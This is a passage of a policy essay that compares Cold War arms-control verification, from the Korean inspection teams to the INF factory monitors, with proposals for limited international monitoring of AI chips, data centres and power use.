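American officials had in mind a recent example of fixed posts that had worked badly. The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from strengthening their forces. Each side could rotate up to 35,000 troops a month and replace worn-out weapons one for one, but only through named ports of entry. A commission of Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak officers was to check this with twenty inspection teams.

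Ten of the teams were stationed at ports of entry, five in each half of Korea. Some of these ports were inland, such as Manpo, a railway crossing on the Chinese border. The other ten teams were mobile and could investigate reported breaches elsewhere, so the system as designed was stronger than the one the Soviet Union proposed in 1955.

In practice the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea split evenly between the Swedes and Swiss, nominated by the American side, and the Poles and Czechoslovaks, nominated by the Communist side. The two groups had equal numbers on every team and could block each other. The Americans complained that the teams in the North saw only what their hosts wanted them to see, and that jet aircraft and other weapons came in by routes that had no team. In the South the teams could follow American deliveries fairly closely, but the South Korean government regarded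 the Polish and Czechoslovak officers as spies and encouraged angry demonstrations against them.

On 31 May 1956 the American-led United Nations Command announced that it was suspending the teams' work in the South. Those teams withdrew to the demilitarised zone in June, and the teams in the North soon followed. A year later the Command stopped observing the limit on new weapons.

Stassen's review had already rejected "any more Korean-type neutral commissions", in the words of the State Department minutes of May 1955. Under his alternative, joint American and Soviet inspection, an American officer at a Soviet junction could have reported to Washington without a Polish colleague's agreement. This would have removed the deadlock, but traffic could still have gone round the posts.

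The comparison is a little unfair to the control posts. The Korean teams had to catch small deliveries spread over years, and they failed if a single trainload of aircraft parts came in on a line they were not watching. Inspectors posted to warn of an attack could miss many trains and still notice that an army was moving.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

A later system of fixed posts worked much better. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, calls the first agreement to dismantle an entire class of nuclear weapons. The treaty required both countries to stop making the banned missiles and allowed each to keep up to thirty inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years from 1988.

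The Americans watched the plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20. It was still building the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and whose first stage looked very similar to the SS-20's from the outside. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

The inspectors patrolled the perimeter and checked the exits day and night. They could measure and weigh vehicles leaving the plant, look inside any big enough to hold a banned missile, and have a limited number of missile canisters opened each year. At Votkinsk the Americans installed a machine that X-rayed the railway cars. In March 1990, during an argument over how to use it, Soviet officials moved a few missiles out without an X-ray. The Americans knew at once that they had missed something and could raise it with Moscow.

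This system avoided most of the problems of the 1955 offer. The treaty named the site, so Moscow could not choose a harmless one. The inspectors covered every exit, and a missile stage is too big to fit through a side door. They had one narrow question to answer, had the right to look inside containers, and did not need to get the answer to Washington within the hour. They would have missed a secret factory somewhere else, just as a control post would have missed an unwatched base, and the two governments relied on satellites and other inspections to detect such a factory.

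Forward bomber bases in 1955 had some of the same features. They were few and hard to replace quickly, and a bomber is about as hard to conceal as a missile stage. Ordinary railway junctions had far more traffic and far more routes around them.

### Posts on the ground and cameras in the air

The worked example supports the Western claim at the Geneva summit that static posts were not enough. Posts in known places leave some areas unobserved, and the flights Eisenhower proposed could have covered those areas.

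In the same example, aircraft could photograph each of the 8 unwatched bases on one day in four, picked at random. If the attacker needs one day to prepare 5 of those bases, the aircraft have about a 76 per cent chance of photographing at least one of the 5 in time. If the preparations take two days, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. Unlike fixed posts, the flights leave the attacker unsure which bases will be observed, provided that the host cannot find out the schedule far enough ahead to hide the preparations.

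But aerial photography also had weaknesses, which Western speeches tended to skip. Somebody had to fly the film home, develop it and study it. The CIA thought that relying on reconnaissance alone might cut the warning of a bomber attack to a few hours, or practically nothing. Cloud could hide a base for days, and the Kola Peninsula is dark for much of the winter. Observers on the ground can count aircraft in the dark and report by radio. In a letter to Bulganin in October 1955, Eisenhower said he hoped they could agree on his plan "not as a cure-all".

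As Dulles reported to the president, Molotov objected in November that the flights would reveal so much that they would frighten people instead of reassuring them. Moscow also worried that the photographs would help an enemy choose targets.

The Soviet objection to aerial photography was reasonable. American analysts admitted in the 1955 estimate that they lacked the evidence to judge what individual northern bases could handle, and in 1957 they did not know where the missile sites were. Photographs would have filled these gaps. Soviet planners would have gained less from the exchange because, as Stassen told the Council, the United States was already much more open. The United States also had a larger bomber force, so it could make better use of a list of targets.

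The argument has limits, though, because a photograph of an airfield shows how many bombers are there as well as where the target is. In 1955 the true number of Soviet bombers would have calmed Washington considerably. From July 1956 the American U-2 spy plane took such photographs without permission, and they helped show that the Soviet bomber force was much smaller than the US Air Force had feared. This reassured the Americans but frightened Moscow, which had been bluffing about the size of its force.

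For later agreements, McDonnell advises making verification intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that it becomes intelligence gathering and gives one side an advantage. By this test, photographing the entire Soviet Union was too intrusive, and a few posts at stations Moscow chose were not intrusive enough. *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968) similarly argues that no inspection system can be foolproof, and that it only has to protect the parties' interests adequately. By then the United States had said it was willing to discuss observation posts as a way to reduce the danger of war by surprise or accident.

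In the spring of 1957, the two sides came close to negotiating over a plan between these two extremes. The eastern inspection zone that Moscow had offered included two of the three areas where bombers would have had to refuel in 1955. Stassen wanted to add the Arctic coast as far as Norway, including the Kola Peninsula, and to have inspectors on the ground as well, from July 1958 at the earliest. According to the State Department minutes, he had not yet raised the extra areas with the Soviet delegation when he explained this to the Council on 23 May. Flights over all three areas, with posts at the forward airfields, would have covered the most likely starting points for a bomber attack on the United States without photographing Moscow. They would have been more useful in 1955, when bombers had fewer ways to avoid those areas.

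## What an offer of limited monitoring could look like for AI

A government with advanced AI companies could make an offer today like the Soviet one of 1955. It would not want inspectors in its laboratories, because they could learn how its best models work or steal copies of them. But companies train those models on thousands of specialised chips, in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. The government could let a rival monitor the chips, the buildings and the electricity use without giving it access to the models.

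Researchers have suggested observers, meters and chip counts as ways to monitor AI, but no government has publicly offered limited monitoring on its own territory. That includes the United States and China, which have agreed to discuss the risks of AI.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks for inspectors: checking that known data centres are used as their owners declare, and checking that there are no large undeclared ones. The Soviet "objects of control" would have covered only the first task.

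Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious work. An offer made in late 2026 would therefore have to rely mostly on simpler measurements.

### Counting chips at factories and borders

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Observers at a few factories could count nearly all new AI chips, and customs officers could record where they went.

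A count of chips would show how fast each country was adding computing power and who first bought the chips, but not what anyone did with them. Factories already count their output and customs officers check shipments, so the technology exists. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and possibly exempting people who buy only a few.

A factory count of chips would miss every chip sold before it began. Buyers can also lie about who they are. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The count would have included those chips but recorded the wrong owner.

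In 1955 Moscow could offer posts on its own railways, but neither Washington nor Beijing could offer this count alone, because TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan. Each could offer to let the other count chips at its own factories and ports, which would be a smaller but still useful step.

### Checking where the chips are

The simplest way to check whether a chip is still at its declared site is to visit the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately, but inspectors would need access to the data centres. A secretive government might prefer a video tour in which a foreign auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates these tours as relatively well established and somewhat less invasive than a visit.

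A newer method checks how far away a chip is by timing its answer to a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a trusted computer sends a message and gets the chip's answer four thousandths of a second later, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from the computer. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

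This reveals a chip's rough location and nothing about its work. It could show that a chip is in the right country, but probably not in the right building. It also misses chips that are unplugged or were never fitted with the feature. Each chip needs a secret digital key to prove that it is the one answering. If someone extracts the key, another computer near the declared site can answer instead. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips.

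The method is at an early stage but has worked in demonstrations, including one on Nvidia's H100 chips (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). An American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips they export. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, published on the website of Senator Banks' office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, stresses that it does not require a "kill switch" for turning chips off remotely. The main association of American chip companies opposes the bill and calls the required features costly and unproven, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

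The bill is meant to keep American chips away from China. To turn the same technology into an offer, the United States would also have to let China check the location of chips in American data centres.

### Observers and recorders at the perimeter

Observers at the gates of a declared data centre would be the closest equivalent to the fixed control posts. They could count the servers going in and out and notice if the site was growing. Because a server is much easier to disguise than a missile, the observers would need the right to open crates, as inspectors at Votkinsk could open some missile canisters. They would learn the size of the site but nothing about the models inside. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as international nuclear inspectors do.

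A recorder on the data centre's internet connection would reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code that identifies a piece of data without containing it. If the owner later declares what the chips were doing, inspectors can check the declaration against the record. So far this is a research method, not equipment that two rival governments have installed and trust. It also cannot find undeclared data centres.

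The host would worry that the recorder was a spying device, and the foreign government would worry that the host had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the devices, which Baker and colleagues consider difficult but possible.

Neither observers nor a recorder would detect someone leaving with a copy of a model on a storage drive unless guards searched everyone at the door.

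### Power readings

A data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips needs about 100 megawatts of power. A meter where the power line enters the building would show whether a supposedly idle site was running, and would give a rough upper limit on how much computing it could do. Because the meter would measure only the building's total power use, it would reveal very little about any model.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to work out from electricity meter readings what AI chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think the readings might distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, but not one kind of training from another. They list predicting how much power a given job should use as an unsolved problem. Even if analysts could predict it to within 5 per cent, the owner of a site with 100,000 chips could use about 5,000 of them for undeclared work without the site's total power use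 looking wrong.

Power records are even less useful for finding undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load all day, and that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. A data centre with its own generator might not appear in the electricity company's records.

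### What a hidden 5 per cent could do

The importance of these gaps depends on how much a cheating government could do with the chips that monitors miss. Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that. Together they perform

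100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site can do about 3 × 10^26 operations in that time. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, a model is a "frontier model" if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

Suppose the government has hidden another 5,000 chips, equal to 5 per cent of the declared number. These chips would need 1,800 days, almost five years, to do the same work. The table gives the figures for other sizes. Its last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of satellite images.

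| Hidden chips | Power needed | Days to do the same work | Days if better algorithms cut the work to a quarter | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9,000 | 2,250 | Probably not |
| 5,000 | 5 MW | 1,800 | 450 | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 900 | 225 | Usually, if nobody disguises it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 90 | 23 | Very likely, though disguise might work |

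Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or chillers that look unusually large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

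On these figures, limited monitoring looks quite good, because the sites easiest to hide are too small to do the work in a useful time. This assumes that the amount of work needed stays the same and that the hidden share is small.

### Better algorithms and older chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed halves every year. A training run that would take 1,800 days on a government's 5,000 hidden chips would take 450 days if it started two years later, and about 112 days if it started four years later.

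Whether that matters depends on what the other side fears. If it fears falling behind, it can take some comfort, because the same improvements also help the 100,000 declared chips, which remain twenty times as powerful as the hidden ones. That ratio is no help if it fears a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon, because the hidden chips will eventually be enough to achieve it.

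Monitoring chips also cannot stop algorithms from improving. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that it cannot rule out researchers developing better algorithms in secret data centres and using them there. They could also read about other people's improvements.

The chips that already exist are a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It had identified the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total, although it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can also be traced, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

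A million chips is about 5 per cent of the world's stock, the same percentage as in the example but 200 times as many chips. Working together, they could do the 90-day job in nine days. They are presumably scattered among many owners, so no one government is likely to have them all. But a government that had secretly collected a tenth of them could match the declared data centre.

Western officials had the same difficulty with nuclear material in the early 1950s. The problem is a little less severe for chips, because old chips fall behind new ones within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for decades. If observers started counting new chips now, the uncounted ones would become a smaller share of the total each year. But better algorithms would make each uncounted chip more useful, and it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

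### What governments have said

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced it as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not issued a matching statement. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the Chinese announcement did not specify what the talks would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Chinese Ambassador Xie Feng had spoken more broadly of the need to "check brakes before setting off".

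In September the US and Chinese governments moved closer to a practical arrangement. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent had proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the proposal. Within a week, the two governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The next exchange in their dialogue was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

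An incident channel is useful, but it carries only what each government chooses to report, so it does not provide the independent observation that control posts at junctions were meant to provide.

In November, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported another understanding between the two presidents. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It would be very hard to verify because an observer watching a missile launch cannot see whether a person or a program made the decision. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to check even after five years of work.

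International bodies have not filled the gap. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but gave neither the power to inspect.

Scholars in both countries have gone further than their governments. In August 2026 Dong Ting of Tsinghua University published the article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). In November Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discussed checking commitments through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

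Some observers already suspect bad faith, much as Western officials did in 1955. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites critics who expect Beijing to use the talks as cover for complaining about export controls. It says they may be right, but that China has grown more attentive as the technology has advanced. A commentary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, calls it regrettable that China has not set out a clear public agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion.

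### How far the comparison with 1955 holds

Like the Soviet offer of fixed control posts, an offer of limited AI monitoring could let a government show large, visible infrastructure while keeping its most secret work private. Advanced AI training depends on big buildings and bulky equipment, as an army depended on railways. Under either arrangement, observers would see only the listed places, so the host could do forbidden work elsewhere.

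A government could fear, as Moscow did about aerial photographs, that a list of its data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union later told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same risk. A list of sites also reveals much less than a description of the work done there.

Monitors of AI development would have more time to send a warning than observers at a Soviet airfield, who might have had only hours. A large training run takes weeks or months, and building a data centre usually takes longer. Monitors could report weekly and still give warning in time, so a broken cable or a slow official would matter much less.

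But AI is harder to monitor in some ways. The Soviet state owned its railways and could order stationmasters to admit foreigners. Private companies own most large AI data centres, and their customers expect secrecy. A government would have to pass a law, attach conditions to licences or persuade the companies to agree. Some of their staff are sympathetic. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, though this falls well short of agreeing to admit Chinese observers.

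Companies can also rent computing power abroad over the internet, whereas troops have to physically cross a border. A Chinese or American firm could train a model in a third country outside the agreement, and the meters at home would show nothing unusual.

The biggest difference is that software can be copied. An armoured division that leaves one junction has to turn up somewhere else. A trained model is a set of files, so a company could train it openly at a declared site, with every meter working, and then send a copy to a hidden one. Running a finished model for a small number of users takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to large-scale computing and admit that a powerful model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Limited monitoring could therefore help show who is training new models, but it would reveal very little about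 where existing ones are.

### Testing an offer cheaply

A government that received such an offer could start by asking for a list of sites, with the number of chips and the power supply at each, before deciding whether the offer was sincere.

The recipient could then compare the list with what it already knew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of data centres with the companies' announcements, and intelligence agencies can presumably do much more. Suppose the recipient secretly knows of 20 sites, and the other government omits a quarter of its sites without knowing which ones the recipient has found. The chance that all 20 appear on the list is 0.75^20, about 0.3 per cent. A government that omitted only its best-hidden sites would be less likely to be caught. So a list that omits known sites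 is strong evidence against the offer, while a list that looks complete is weaker evidence for it. A list that includes large sites the recipient had never found would be the most encouraging result.

The next step could be a trial in both countries. Each government would choose one data centre from the other's list, and both would install identical meters and admit a few observers for 90 days. To test the monitoring, each host could run some undeclared jobs and keep their dates in a sealed envelope until the end. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends such exercises, in which experts try to beat the system before anyone relies on it.

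Even if the monitors detected all ten planted jobs, their true detection rate could be well below 100 per cent, because monitors who catch only 74 per cent of such jobs will catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The trial would also test only the chosen sites. But it would answer many of the practical questions that the Soviet text left open, and would cost very little compared with a data centre.

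The recipient should also promise a reply by a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after receiving the list. It could accept the trial, refuse with reasons, or send written questions. In 1955 Bulganin was still waiting for a Western answer ten weeks after Malik presented the plan. A deadline would have made the lack of an answer harder to explain, though it would not have made Washington want a treaty.

Harack and colleagues write that good verification can turn "strategic deadlocks" into compromises. This is true of governments that refuse because they fear being cheated, but not of a government in what Evangelista calls Deadlock, which prefers no agreement even if the other side would comply. A dated reply to an offer of a cheap trial would help tell these cases apart, since a government that fears cheating has a reason to want the trial.

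### The danger of false assurance

The case against accepting a partial offer is that it might be worse than nothing. Suppose monitors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting forbidden work at declared sites and a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. A government that intends to cheat will use the hidden site, so the chance of catching it is close to 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues likewise say that a system is about as strong as its weakest part. Ministers would regularly receive reports of full compliance at the declared data centres. They might relax, spend less on intelligence or slow their own research while their rival carried on. The Soviet proposal of 1955 contained the same warning about nuclear inspection.

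This objection is serious, but it overlooks what a violator loses by avoiding the monitored data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that violators would prefer to use those centres, because most of the computing power is there. If they can't, they have to buy chips through front companies, build a site in secret and find people to run it, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, although they expect the numbers to fall as AI does more of the work.

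The danger also depends on what the recipient gives in return. A recipient that only opens the same number of its own sites loses little if the other side cheats. It could safely agree to somewhat more, such as announcing very large training runs in advance. Any such agreement should expire after a year or two unless both sides renew it, because better algorithms will keep making it possible to cheat with smaller sites.

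A promise to stop developing more powerful AI would need much stronger checks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement to stop such development, led by the United States and China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips. A government that will not open its laboratories is unlikely to offer that. If it offered meters at a dozen large data centres instead, a rival would be unwise to rely on them and stop its own work.
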